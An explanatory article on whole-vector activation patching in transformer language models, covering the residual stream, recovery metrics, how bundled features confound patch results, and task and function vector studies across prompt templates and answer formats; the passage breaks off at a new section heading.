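# Whole-vector activation patching and bundled features in the residual stream

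## What does activation patching replace, and what is in the vector?

Activation patching is a technique for finding which internal states of a neural network cause a given output. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network does by analyzing its internal computations. A researcher runs a language model on one text, saves some of the numbers it computes, inserts them into a run on a second text, and checks whether the second output changes to match the first. A patch can be as small as a single neuron or as large as the model's entire state at one word. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise starting with large patches and then narrowing them. Patching the entire state at a word replaces a lot of information at once, and what it replaces depends on how a transformer, the type of network behind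 current language models, builds up that state.

### The residual stream

A transformer first splits text into tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Researchers call the intermediate values activations.

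Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions in the text. It consists of several attention heads. At each position a head assigns weights to that position and all earlier ones, takes a weighted sum of the vectors there, and applies a linear transformation to the result. Later positions are out of its reach. The second part, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on one position at a time. Neither part overwrites the vector that it starts from. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the update as a plain sum:

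vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

The residual stream is the running vector at each token position, to which every layer adds its output. GPT-2 small, the model used in much of the research on patching, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Leaving bias terms aside, the vector at one position after the sixth layer is the sum of 79 terms: the token's initial vector, 72 head outputs and 6 MLP outputs. The sum does not show which component produced which part of it. Because the heads bring in information from earlier positions, the vector at the last word of "The Colosseum is in" may contain more information about the Colosseum than about the word "in".

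After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by the unembedding matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. Patching one attention head changes one of the many terms summed in the residual stream, while a whole-vector patch replaces the entire sum.

### A patch in three runs

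*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) illustrates activation patching with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in".

1. In the source run, the model processes the Eiffel Tower prompt, which it continues with "Paris". The experimenter saves the activations.
2. In the base run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt, and the experimenter records the output, here "Rome".
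3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but at one site (a layer and a token position, or several positions) the experimenter overwrites the activation with its value from the source run. Everything after that point runs as usual on the altered state.

If the third run gives "Paris", the activation at that site was enough, in the setting of the Colosseum prompt, to turn the answer.

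At some sites, the result of a patch is known in advance. The two runs have identical vectors at the opening "The", because no position draws on later ones, so a patch there does nothing. If the experimenter replaces the initial vectors of every token that differs, the patched run is the same as the source run. Only the unembedding follows the last layer, so copying the final vector at the final token always reproduces the source output in full. Sites between these extremes are more interesting because their results can't be known in advance.

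In Lincroft and colleagues' browser tool, copying the layer-20 vector at "Tower" into the Colosseum prompt changes the prediction from "Rome" to "Paris". The tool can also apply the unembedding directly to an intermediate vector, a method called the logit lens. For this vector, the top token is "France", and "Paris" comes third. The logit lens is only approximate, but this result suggests that the copied vector did not represent only Paris.

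Watching the top answer flip is a crude measure, since many patches shift the scores without changing the winner. The usual finer measure is the logit difference (LD), the logit of one answer minus the logit of the other:

LD = logit("Paris") − logit("Rome")

Recovery then puts the effect of a patch on a common scale:

recovery = (LD of patched run − LD of base run) / (LD of source run − LD of base run)

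A recovery of 0 means the patch did not change LD, and 1 means it changed LD as much as switching the whole input would. Suppose LD is −4 in the base run, +4 in the source run and +2 in the patched run. Recovery is then 6/8, or 0.75. It can also be below 0 or above 1.

Taking a difference has two advantages. First, adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change the softmax output, so a single logit has no absolute meaning, but LD equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Second, anything that raises both cities' logits equally, such as evidence that a place name comes next, cancels out. Zhang and Nanda prefer LD to raw probability, partly because measuring probability can miss components that work against the right answer.

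The recovery score can be misleading, though. In the invented example, a patch that flattened all the logits would bring LD to 0 and score a recovery of 0.5 without supplying any information about Paris, so it helps to look at the separate logits too.

### Restoring and damaging

In many experiments one of the two prompts is a deliberately spoiled version of the other. Researchers then speak of a clean and a corrupted run, and they can patch in either direction. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the clean one was necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first denoising and the second noising, and they stress that neither result implies the other. Their illustration is an imaginary circuit in which a component C depends on two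 others, A and B:

| Circuit | Restore only A, or only B, in the corrupted run | Damage only A, or only B, in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | Nothing happens | The behaviour breaks |
| C needs either A or B | The behaviour returns | Nothing happens |

An experimenter who patches in only one direction can therefore miss a component that matters. Real models contain something like the "either" case. When a researcher disables an attention head, backup heads sometimes replace part of its contribution. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup heads replaced about 0.7 of the lost contribution, so a damage test would show less than a third of the head's normal effect.

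A component can be sufficient to restore a behavior even when the behavior also depends on earlier components. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words. Damaging either component breaks the completion. Restoring the head alone does not bring "Prize" back, but restoring the neuron alone does, because the neuron's saved value already reflects what the head did in the clean run. Similarly, a residual-stream vector from layer 20 carries the accumulated results of twenty layers, so a successful patch there is weak evidence about which of those results mattered.

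Whether the copied vector is sufficient also depends on the base run. The Colosseum prompt contains its own "is in", so a patch can succeed even if the vector carries no information that the answer should be a location.

Neither the Eiffel Tower prompt nor the Colosseum prompt is corrupted, and a single patch both promotes "Paris" and suppresses "Rome", so which run to call "clean" is a matter of convention. The terms "source" and "base" avoid that choice.

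### Where the method comes from

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) studied gender bias in GPT-2 models using mediation analysis, a statistical method that can measure how much of a drug's effect passes through some intermediate event. After "The nurse said that", the probability was about 3.1% for "he" and 22.4% for "she", a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to about 13.1. To measure a component's indirect effect, they left "nurse" in the prompt and set that component to the value it would have had with "man". This is a patch, and the logarithm of their ratio is a logit difference. On one set of sentences, intervening on 10 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small had as much effect as intervening on all of them.

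A second line of work began with a theory of when a simple causal model faithfully summarizes a more complex one. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) traces the theory's central operation, the interchange intervention, to papers by Geiger and others from 2020 and 2021. An interchange intervention runs a model on a base input while fixing chosen variables at the values they would take under a source input. The 2023 paper proposes using "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms.

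Meng and colleagues made the method widely known with *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They needed only one prompt per fact because they added random noise to the initial vectors of the subject's tokens rather than naming another landmark. They then restored single vectors from the clean run. Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, the correct answer had an average probability of 27.0% in clean runs. After the noise, restoring the most effective single vector at the subject's last token brought it to 19.5% on average. In an example from Hase and colleagues' *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), noise of this kind cut the probability of "Seattle" as the city of the Space Needle from 0.923 to 0.001.

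The choice between noise and a swapped name affects the results. When Zhang and Nanda patched MLP activations for factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise gave peaks two to five times as high as swaps did. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states that ordinary text never produces, and they recommend swaps. The choice also affects what a whole-vector patch restores. Noise damages everything the subject's tokens contribute, so the patch puts all of it back. Swapping one landmark for another leaves what they share in place, so the patch doesn't need to restore it.

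Activation patching is also called causal tracing, causal mediation analysis, resample ablation or representation denoising, though these terms don't all mean exactly the same thing. "Causal tracing" sometimes means only the version with noise, and "resample ablation" usually means patching in the damaging direction. The base run is also called the destination or target run.

### A standard test sentence

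Many patching experiments use one grammatical task, indirect object identification (IOI). The prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. GPT-2 small does this well, and Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit, a set of attention heads that work together. Some heads respond to the repetition of "John". Others, called name movers, act at the last token and copy the name they attend to into the output. Across 500 such prompts, Zhang and Nanda found that the name movers placed an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name.

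The task is popular because an experimenter can alter the template in controlled ways, but a small alteration can change more than one thing. If the source prompt keeps the opening "Mary and John" but has Mary give the drink, the answer changes from "Mary", the first name in the opening, to "John", the second. The answer's name and position therefore change together. If the source prompt also reverses the opening to "John and Mary", the answer is still "John" but comes first, so only the name changes.

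### What one vector may hold

To describe how two vectors differ, we need a unit smaller than the vector. Single neurons mostly don't work as that unit. Each neuron in an MLP layer is one number, and most are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated kinds of input. The coordinates of the residual stream are, if anything, less likely to have individual meanings, because they lack the nonlinear step, applied to each number separately, that encourages neurons to specialise.

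The usual alternative is to look for features. The term has no agreed definition. It generally means a property of the input that the activation represents, and many researchers model it as a direction in the space of possible vectors, which may run across many coordinates. Early word vectors gave the idea its classic example: subtracting the vector for "Spain" from that for "Madrid" and adding "France" lands close to "Paris", as if one direction encoded being a capital. On this linear picture an activation *h* is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions:

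*h* ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each *d* is a fixed direction, and each *a* measures how strongly its feature is present in the text. The number of features, *n*, may exceed the number of coordinates, which is called superposition. A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so some features must overlap, and measuring one also picks up traces of others. The overlap causes little interference as long as most features are absent most of the time. Ferrando and colleagues cite small artificial models in which superposition appeared once the features were rare enough, and evidence of it in the early layers of a language model.

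All this remains a working hypothesis. Geiger and colleagues worry that the linear picture is too restrictive and would leave room for curved or otherwise nonlinear features, with experiments to decide. The arithmetic of a whole-vector patch doesn't depend on the outcome, since the patch always adds the difference between the source vector and the base vector. If the linear picture holds, that difference is

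(a₁ in source − a₁ in base)d₁ + (a₂ in source − a₂ in base)d₂ + … 

The patch leaves features with equal strength in both runs unchanged. It changes all the others together, each by the full difference between the runs, and these are the bundled features of that patch. A patch confined to one feature would change only that feature.

A single vector can bundle many features. A vector late in "The Colosseum is in" may represent the task, which is to name a location, and the kind of place wanted, since "in the city of" and "in the country of" call for different answers. It may also represent the current token, its position in the sentence, and style in a broad sense, including the language of the text, which would change in an Italian version of the prompt even though the landmark would not. Some of the properties it represents may have no name, because no one has a complete inventory of what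 these models encode.

Choosing prompts carefully keeps much of this constant. Swapping the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower preserves the language and the question, but it changes the country as well as the city, the type of building from an amphitheatre to an iron tower, its age from ancient to modern, and its name from one word to two. The patch carries over any of these differences that the model represents at the patched site, while the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" measures only the effect on the choice of city.

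## Why can a whole-vector patch restore behaviour for the wrong reason?

Researchers usually run a patch to test an idea about one feature. Suppose someone suspects that the vector at the last token represents the task. They copy that vector from a run that performs the task into a run that doesn't, and the behaviour returns. This result fits the hypothesis, but the patch also copied every other difference between the two vectors, and any of those could have restored the behaviour.

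### One number for a sum of effects

On the linear picture, a whole-vector patch changes every feature by the full difference between the two runs. Write cᵢ for that change in feature *i*, and let sᵢ be the sensitivity of the output measure to feature *i*, meaning how much the logit difference, say, rises per unit of that feature while everything else stays fixed. For small changes, the effect of the patch is approximately

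effect ≈ c₁s₁ + c₂s₂ + … + cₙsₙ

This is a first-order approximation, so it treats each sensitivity as constant and leaves out interactions between features. Nanda uses the same idea in *Attribution Patching* to estimate the effects of patches without running them. The method subtracts the base activation from the source activation, multiplies each coordinate of the difference by the gradient of the output measure, and adds up the products. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that if a researcher splits the vector into perpendicular parts and patches each part separately, the effects add up, to first order, to the effect of the whole-vector patch, however the parts are chosen.

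The experimenter measures only the total effect of the patched features. A recovery of 1 could come from one feature alone, from ten features contributing a tenth each, or from one feature contributing 1.5 while the others together contribute −0.5. A recovery of 0 is also ambiguous, because two large contributions of opposite sign can cancel. Running more prompt pairs reduces noise, but it can't separate the effects of two features that change together in every pair.

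### A worked example

Imagine a model whose output depends on a single vector with four coordinates: task, token, position and style. The base vector is (0, 0, 0, 0), the source vector is (1, 1, 1, 1), and the output measure is

3 × token + 1 × position

The measure is 0 in the base run and 4 in the source run. A whole-vector patch raises it to 4, which is full recovery. The token contributes 3, the position contributes 1, and the task and style contribute nothing. A researcher looking for a task representation would see the result they predicted, even though the task coordinate has no effect on the output.

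A second source can expose the error. Let its vector be (1, 0, 0, 1), so that it differs from the base only in task and style. If the task were responsible, this patch should restore the behaviour too, but it gives 0. Such a test is a control patch: its source shares some properties with the main source and lacks others, so that rival explanations predict different results. (Its effect still has to be divided by the original pair's 4. The control source scores 0 when run by itself, so it gives no scale of its own.)

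The control leaves the task and style features bundled. In a real model nobody knows the formula, so a result of 0 could also come from a task effect of +2 and a style effect of −2 cancelling out. A source prompt that changed only the task would isolate its effect, but it may not be possible to write one.

Tanyel and Ayvaz ran a comparison of this kind on real sentences. CausalGym, a benchmark of grammatical tasks, tests whether a model makes the verb agree with its subject. Its pairs change the noun along with its number, for instance from "senators" to "minister", so any effect could come from either change or both. Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the pairs so that one set changed only the number and another only the noun. Changing only the noun moved the output by 0.00 of the total effect on average, so the choice of noun probably doesn't explain the effect, though upward shifts on some pairs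 could have cancelled out downward shifts on others. They point out that the rebuilt pairs still can't separate number from some feature of the plural form itself, because "senators" and "senator" differ in both.

### Features that work only together

Now keep the same vectors but change the output measure to

4 × task × token

The whole-vector patch again gives 4. Patching only the task or only the token gives 0, because the two are multiplied and the unpatched one is still 0 in the base run. The separate effects add up to 0, while the joint effect is 4. In the source run, removing either feature lowers the result from 4 to 0, so the separate losses add up to 8. The task therefore has no fixed share of the effect.

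This also changes how to read the control patch. The source (1, 0, 0, 1) gives 0 under both measures. In the first model that is because the task does nothing, and in the second because the task needs the token. A further source with the token and position changed but the task left alone tells the two models apart:

| Source (task, token, position, style) | 3 × token + 1 × position | 4 × task × token |
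|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 4 |
| (1, 0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | 4 | 0 |

If a control fails to restore the behaviour, the features it carries aren't enough by themselves to restore it, but they may still contribute.

Redundant features, where either is enough, produce the opposite pattern: the separate effects add up to more than the whole.

*Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) measures an interaction inside a single vector in small looped transformers, which pass their state through the same blocks several times. The models start from one entity in a knowledge graph and follow a list of relations from entity to entity. In one of the paper's two designs, the vector at each relation's position comes to represent the entity reached so far, and the next position builds on it.

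A newly computed vector for the second entity supported the next step well (score 0.650). After further passes the score fell to 0.038, although the logit lens still decoded the correct entity from the vector in 96.9% of cases. Adding one fixed direction to the old vector restored the score to 0.698, and subtracting that direction from a fresh vector cut it to 0.031. The same entity could therefore be useful or nearly useless for the next step, depending on a second property of the vector that Liang and colleagues call its computational status.

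Their other design shows a similar effect for relations. Replacing a relation's vector with its own later state, taken from after the model had used that relation, left only 9.4% of the next steps correct at one position beyond the training length. Adding a direction estimated from earlier positions brought accuracy back to 93.8%, the level without any patch. Adding a random direction of the same length left accuracy at 9.4%, so the size of the added vector alone does not explain the recovery.

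The input token and its position never changed in this second experiment, so a list of the visible differences between prompts would have missed the property that mattered. Liang and colleagues therefore warn that replacing a whole residual vector may transfer an item's content, its computational status and other context together. They studied tiny models, with three blocks and vectors of 256 numbers, trained on artificial tasks. Their results show that such interactions occur, but not how common they are in large language models.

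### Why linear estimates struggle with whole vectors

If the first-order sum were accurate, it would save a lot of computation. Nanda's method needs two forward passes and one backward pass to estimate every patch for a prompt pair, whereas real patching needs a new forward pass for each patch. He estimates that his method is about 30,000 times faster for all the attention heads at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

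On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the estimates agreed well with real patches for attention heads and most layer outputs, but badly for whole residual-stream vectors and the first MLP's output. A head's output is usually a small part of the stream, so patching it moves the stream only slightly from the base run. Patching the whole vector moves it much further, and the slopes measured at the base run may no longer hold there.

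The first issue is saturation. With all other scores held fixed, the weight a head gives to one position is an S-shaped function of that position's score, nearly flat at both ends. At a score of −6, the weight is about 0.002. If a patch raises the score by 12, a linear estimate from the slope at −6 gives a rise in weight of about 0.03, but the actual rise is about 0.995.

Normalisation can also make the estimate inaccurate. Before each part of a layer reads the residual stream, the model rescales the vector to a standard length, which GPT-2 does with LayerNorm. Consider a simplified version that divides a two-coordinate vector by its length and then reads the second coordinate. A small step from (1, 0) to (1, 0.1) changes the reading by almost exactly 0.1, which matches the slope at (1, 0). For a step from (1, 0) to (1, 3), the same slope gives a change of 3, but the real change is only about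 0.95 because the vector is now longer and is divided by a larger number. Nanda had expected the estimate to work almost perfectly near the final layer, where little computation remains, but found that LayerNorm made it inaccurate there.

The remaining problem is that features can interact. In the product example, both slopes are 0 at the base run, so the linear estimate of the whole patch's effect is 0, while the actual effect is 4. Nanda calls this multi-feature dependence, and a whole vector is likely to contain several features that depend on one another.

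Tanyel and Ayvaz get much better estimates at the last position after the final block. Across thirteen models, the median error per model ranged from 0.05% to 3.8% of the true effect. They measured the slopes halfway between the base and source vectors, which cancels the leading error for a whole-vector patch. They also averaged over many pairs, most of which they ran in both directions.

That error generally remains when we patch only part of the vector, even if the estimate for the whole vector is very accurate. In the product example, the task and token are both ½ at the halfway point, where the slope for each is 2. The estimated total is 2 + 2 = 4, which is correct. But the estimate attributes 2 to the task and 2 to the token, while patching either one alone gives 0.

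### Where full recovery is certain

Copying the final vector at the final token always gives full recovery, and a more general rule covers other sites. Tanyel and Ayvaz define a cut as a site whose vectors determine the output, given only things that both runs share, such as the weights and the numbering of positions. They call two kinds of cut complete:

- all the positions of one layer, if the two prompts have the same length and line up token by token;
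- the last position after the final block, where only the last normalisation and the conversion to logits remain.

A whole-vector patch at a complete cut always has exactly the same effect as switching the entire input. Everything after the cut computes the output from the vectors at the cut and the shared items. The patch replaces the base run's vectors with the source run's, so the rest of the computation has the same inputs as in the source run and produces the same output.

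Unlike the first-order sum, this identity is exact even when features interact. It also holds regardless of what the vectors represent, even in an untrained network with random weights. Full recovery at a complete cut is therefore a good check that the patching code works, but it is not evidence that the site represents a task, a name or anything else. In the four-coordinate model, for example, the output depends on only one vector, so the recovery of 1 was guaranteed.

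Patching a single position can carry the same guarantee as patching a whole layer. Suppose the prompts are "Dogs bark and cats" and "Dogs bark and cows", and each final word is one token. Earlier positions can't attend to the last one, so their vectors are identical in the two runs at every layer. By the same reasoning as in the proof, copying the last position's vector at any layer reproduces the source output in full. A researcher who patched each layer in turn would find perfect recovery everywhere because the prompts differ only at that position, but might conclude that the model represents the animal's sound from the first layer.

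Most single-position patches are not complete cuts, so their scores have to be measured. In one of Tanyel and Ayvaz's examples, Qwen2.5-0.5B reads a short film review in which two words carry the sentiment, such as "sweet" and "cherished". At layer 2, replacing the vector at either word moves the answer about half as far as replacing the whole layer. At layer 10, replacing the vector at the verb moves it only 0.09 of the full distance. These scores give some evidence of where the model stores the information that separates the two reviews, but not of what form that information takes.

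### Sufficiency, content and use

Reports of a successful patch can run together three claims that need different evidence.

- **Sufficiency:** something in the vector is enough to change the answer in this base run.
- **Content:** the vector represents the named feature.
- **Use:** the model normally relies on that feature at this site to produce the behaviour.

When the patched site is not a complete cut, a successful patch is direct evidence only of sufficiency. In the first four-coordinate model, the source vector represents the task, since its task coordinate is 1, and patching it in restores the behaviour. Yet the model does not use the task. A researcher could correctly decode the task from the vector, patch the vector successfully, and still wrongly conclude that the model uses the task. Similarly, the logit lens could decode the entity from Liang and colleagues' older entity vectors,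 but the next step barely responded to it.

In the IOI task, patching can show that a vector is enough to restore the behaviour without showing what information in it is responsible. Nanda patched the residual stream between "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" and the same sentence with Mary as the giver. In early layers, patching at the second mention of the giver's name restored the behaviour. Around layers 7 and 8, the effective position moved directly to the last token, skipping the words in between. This jump shows where the information about the giver travels, but at least two mechanisms would produce it. The model might mark the second "John" as a repeated name and send that mark to the last token. Or it might send the name "John" itself and match it to the earlier name at the last token. Patching the whole vector at the right position would transfer either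 signal, so researchers had to study the individual heads separately to establish that the model detects the repetition first.

A whole-vector patch has one advantage as evidence of use, because it copies a state that the model computed from a real input and wasn't trained to produce an effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore treat its effect as a measure of what the network itself passes through a site. They compare trained patches on parts of the vector against it, since these can have a larger effect than the whole-vector patch. But this measure applies to the site as a whole and doesn't attribute the effect to any named feature.

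### What a closely matched pair controls

Defenders of activation patching can reply that good experiments change only some features between runs. Nanda describes a model as a mass of circuits, many of which are active on any input. On an IOI sentence, some probably detect that the text is English, assemble names from several tokens, recognize the second clause, or predict that a name comes next. Changing only the giver's name leaves nearly all of these circuits in the same state in both runs. In the notation above, their cᵢ is 0, so the patch can't transfer them, whatever their sensitivity.

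Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" as an example. Patching between them can find components that respond to the difference between the two politicians, but it will not find components that register only that the sentence is about a political leader or that the answer should be a country.

This defence is strong, and it doesn't depend on features being directions. If two runs compute the same internal value, copying it from one to the other changes nothing, however the model encodes it. Matching also helps with interactions. In the product example, suppose the base run already has the task, so the vectors are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0). The patch then changes only the token and gives the full 4. The task is still essential, but the base run supplies it.

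Running each pair in both directions removes another kind of bias. "John" is a more common token than "Mary", and in Nanda's example a fixed bias in GPT-2 small raises John's logit by about 1 relative to Mary's, while the total logit difference is about 3. Averaging over pairs with the names swapped cancels this bias.

An experiment with matched prompts can't show anything about what it holds fixed. Nanda notes that his IOI patches don't show how the model recognises that the sentence calls for an indirect object. In the matched product example, a researcher could easily report that the token alone produces the answer, which is true only where the task is already present. Heimersheim and Nanda likewise limit any patching result to the kind of prompts used to produce it. They recommend narrow changes for exploring what a component tracks, and a wider range of prompts that vary every part of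 the hypothesis for confirming a proposed circuit.

The defence is strongest when the claim is about the one property that the pair varies, and when that property is the only difference at the patched site. The wording of the prompts doesn't guarantee either condition. When an IOI pair changes both the answer's name and its position, we can't tell from full recovery which one the patch supplied. Nanda reports that the circuit tracks the two separately and that either is highly effective by itself.

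Changing even one word can cause several differences inside the model, because later layers compute new features from that word. A patch from Merkel to Biden at the last token of the name might supply the country itself, or some other fact about the person that later layers use to work out the country.

Some differences are hard to remove by rewording, as with number and plural form. The problem is worse for a hypothesis about something as broad as the task, because testing it means varying the task, and prompts for different tasks usually also differ in wording, answers and format.

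## Does a patch carry the task, or the wording and style of its prompt?

Language models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model may continue with "Yellow", although no instruction asks for a colour. Its weights don't change, so its activations must represent the task in some form. From 2023 on, several groups reported that they could move a task from one prompt to another as a single vector. But a prompt that shows a task also has a wording, a layout and an expected form of answer, and the same vector could carry any of these.

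### Vectors that appeared to hold a task

In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) copied the whole residual-stream vector at the final arrow of a prompt with examples to the same layer at the arrow of a prompt that contained only a new word. They tested this patch on 18 tasks, such as translating from French and naming a country's capital, in seven open models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, and chose the best layer on separate data. With the patch, the models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with the examples in the prompt. Without the examples or the patch, they reached only 10–20%.

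The source prompt ended in a dummy word, such as "Plum", whose answer was usually wrong for the base prompt. A vector that contained only the colour of plums could not have produced "Yellow" for "Corn". Hendel and colleagues also patched the vector for one task into prompts with examples of another. When the examples turned present-tense verbs into the past tense, a patched vector for "-ing" forms made the model give the "-ing" form 95% of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, the model followed the patched task 77% and 78% of the time.

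These results are strong, but they can't show whether the patch depends on the arrow layout or transfers it, because the source and base prompts both used that layout. When Hendel and colleagues applied the logit lens to a vector for the capitals task, the top ten tokens included "capital" and "cities", but also "Paris", "Madrid" and "London". The vector apparently represented some likely answers as well as the task.

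A later paper, *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt. If so, the vector could easily include the layout of those particular examples.

Todd and colleagues used averages instead in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2024). They first found the attention heads whose outputs do most to restore the right answer in prompts with scrambled examples. They then averaged each head's output at the last position over many prompts for one task, summed the averages, and added the result to the residual stream of a new prompt. Averaging removes details that vary from prompt to prompt, such as the query word, but keeps whatever the prompts share, including their layout. Todd and colleagues found that these function vectors could also make the model perform the task in differently formatted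 prompts and in ordinary text. Later researchers often treated the vectors as representations of the task itself.

Variengien and Winsor (2023) patched questions rather than tasks shown by example. They took a prompt that asked a question about one text and copied its residual-stream vector, at the last position and a middle layer, into a prompt that asked a different question about another text. The model then tended to answer the first question using the second text. Where that answer appears only in the second text, the patch can't have worked by copying a finished answer, but it could still have carried the question's phrasing or the type of answer the question called for.

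### New wording

A simple test of portability is to take the vector from one phrasing of a task and use it in another. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) did this for 12 tasks with eight templates each. The templates for antonyms include "The opposite of {X} is", "antonym({X}) =" and "What is the antonym of {X}?", where {X} is the query word. The paper tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, for a total of 4,032 ordered pairs of templates across the six models.

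For each template, Nadaf averaged the final-position residual vector over 15 prompts with worked examples and subtracted the average for the same 15 queries without examples. The experiment then added the difference, at various strengths and layers, to prompts in the same template or in another, and kept the best accuracy. These are some of the results for the Llama base model:

| Task | No vector | Vector from the same template | Vector from other templates |
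|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.46 | 0.738 | 0.744 |
| Plural | 0.45 | 0.845 | 0.887 |
| Past tense | 0.50 | 0.892 | 0.793 |
| Country's capital | 0.08 | 0.665 | 0.632 |
| English to Spanish | 0.56 | 0.833 | 0.656 |

Across the six models, changing the template lowered accuracy by only 0.02 to 0.06 on average, excluding tasks on which the method had failed from the start. Translation into Spanish had the largest drop. Vectors transferred about as well between styles of template (natural, symbolic, question and formal) as within one style. Individual templates varied more than these averages suggest, with same-template accuracy on antonyms ranging from 0.10 to 0.92. If a template produced a weak vector, that vector usually transferred poorly to all templates, so Nadaf attributes most failures to the source template rather than to a mismatch between templates.

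Nadaf concludes that the vectors hold an abstract instruction that doesn't depend on style. The experiment gives better evidence that the vectors don't depend on style than that they hold an instruction. Every template states its task, so the base prompt already specifies an antonym or a capital, and the vector doesn't need to supply that information.

With five examples in the prompt, the Llama base model gets 84% of the capitals right, so it has evidently learned most of them. Without examples it gets 8%, even though each prompt is a request for the capital. Much of what the examples add could therefore be the form of the answer, such as replying at once with a single name. A vector that carried only the form would transfer well between templates and raise accuracy a lot. Nadaf compares the steered prompts with unsteered ones, with and without examples, which doesn't rule out this possibility.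 A better control would be to add the vector for plurals to the prompts for capitals. If it helped as much as the vector for capitals, the vectors would be supplying something more general than the task.

Both averages come from the same template, so subtracting one from the other should cancel much of what the template's wording contributes. A whole-vector patch involves no subtraction, so we can't infer from Nadaf's results how much of the wording it would carry.

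### New answer formats

Changing the format of the answer makes a much bigger difference. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) built function vectors for seven relations, including antonyms, synonyms and causes, in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The prompts for each relation came in three formats: open-ended in English, open-ended in another language, and multiple-choice in English.

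For the same relation, the vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly perpendicular. Vectors from the same type of format clustered tightly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90 in Llama 3.1 70B, where 1 would mean the same direction. The vectors still clustered by format when Opiełka and colleagues changed the multiple-choice prompts so that the answer was a word, which suggests that the clustering doesn't arise only because multiple-choice prompts call for a letter and the others for a word.

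They then added the vectors to a prompt with three antonym pairs, two English–French translation pairs and the query "salty". Without a vector, Llama 3.1 70B gave a 49% probability to the beginning of "salé", the French translation, and 2% to "sweet". The table lists the tokens whose probability rose most, with the rise in percentage points. The last column shows results for a second kind of vector, the concept vector, which is made from heads whose outputs are similar for the same relation in every format.

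| Format of the source prompts | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple-choice English | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" begin French antonyms of "salty", such as "sucré" and "doux", so the French function vector carried both the antonym relation and a bias towards French. Anyone measuring only the probability of "sweet" would have missed the relation and might have reported that the vector didn't transfer the task. The multiple-choice vector mostly produced the bracket that comes before an answer's letter.

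The push towards French wasn't quite specific to French, since function vectors from Spanish prompts favoured the French translation almost as much. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the vectors carry a general signal for translation or a foreign language. Researchers designing controls could easily overlook such a signal, because they would naturally think of French and Spanish as two different formats.

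They also patched single heads between formats. The base prompts had scrambled examples that no longer showed the relation, and the source prompts had intact ones. These are the largest average increases in the probability of the right answer that any one head of Llama 3.1 70B produced:

| Source format | Into open-ended English | Into open-ended French | Into multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | – | 0.22 | 0.02 |
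| Open-ended French | 0.41 | – | 0.01 |
| Multiple-choice English | 0.23 | 0.12 | – |

Patches carry something useful between prompt formats, except into multiple-choice prompts. Those require extra steps, such as comparing the options, and a head's output from an open-ended run may not help with them. Without matching figures for patches within one format, we can't say what share of the effect is lost when the format changes.

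The concept vectors had little effect in prompts without examples, even though they might look like the pure task representation that the function vectors were not. The patching experiments also never identified their heads as important. The concept vectors did work in the "salty" prompt, which already contained antonym pairs. In a Spanish version of that test, concept vectors taken from English prompts favoured the Spanish antonym, so the prompt seems to have supplied the language. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that concept vectors can strengthen a task that is already present but can't start one. Similarly, in the earlier product example, a feature has an effect only when the base run supplies its partner.

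The two kinds of head occur in similar layers, so a whole-vector patch would copy the outputs of both. Opiełka and colleagues didn't test such a patch. They added sums of head outputs at ten or fifteen times their natural strength, or replaced one head at a time.

### When a control has as much effect as the patch

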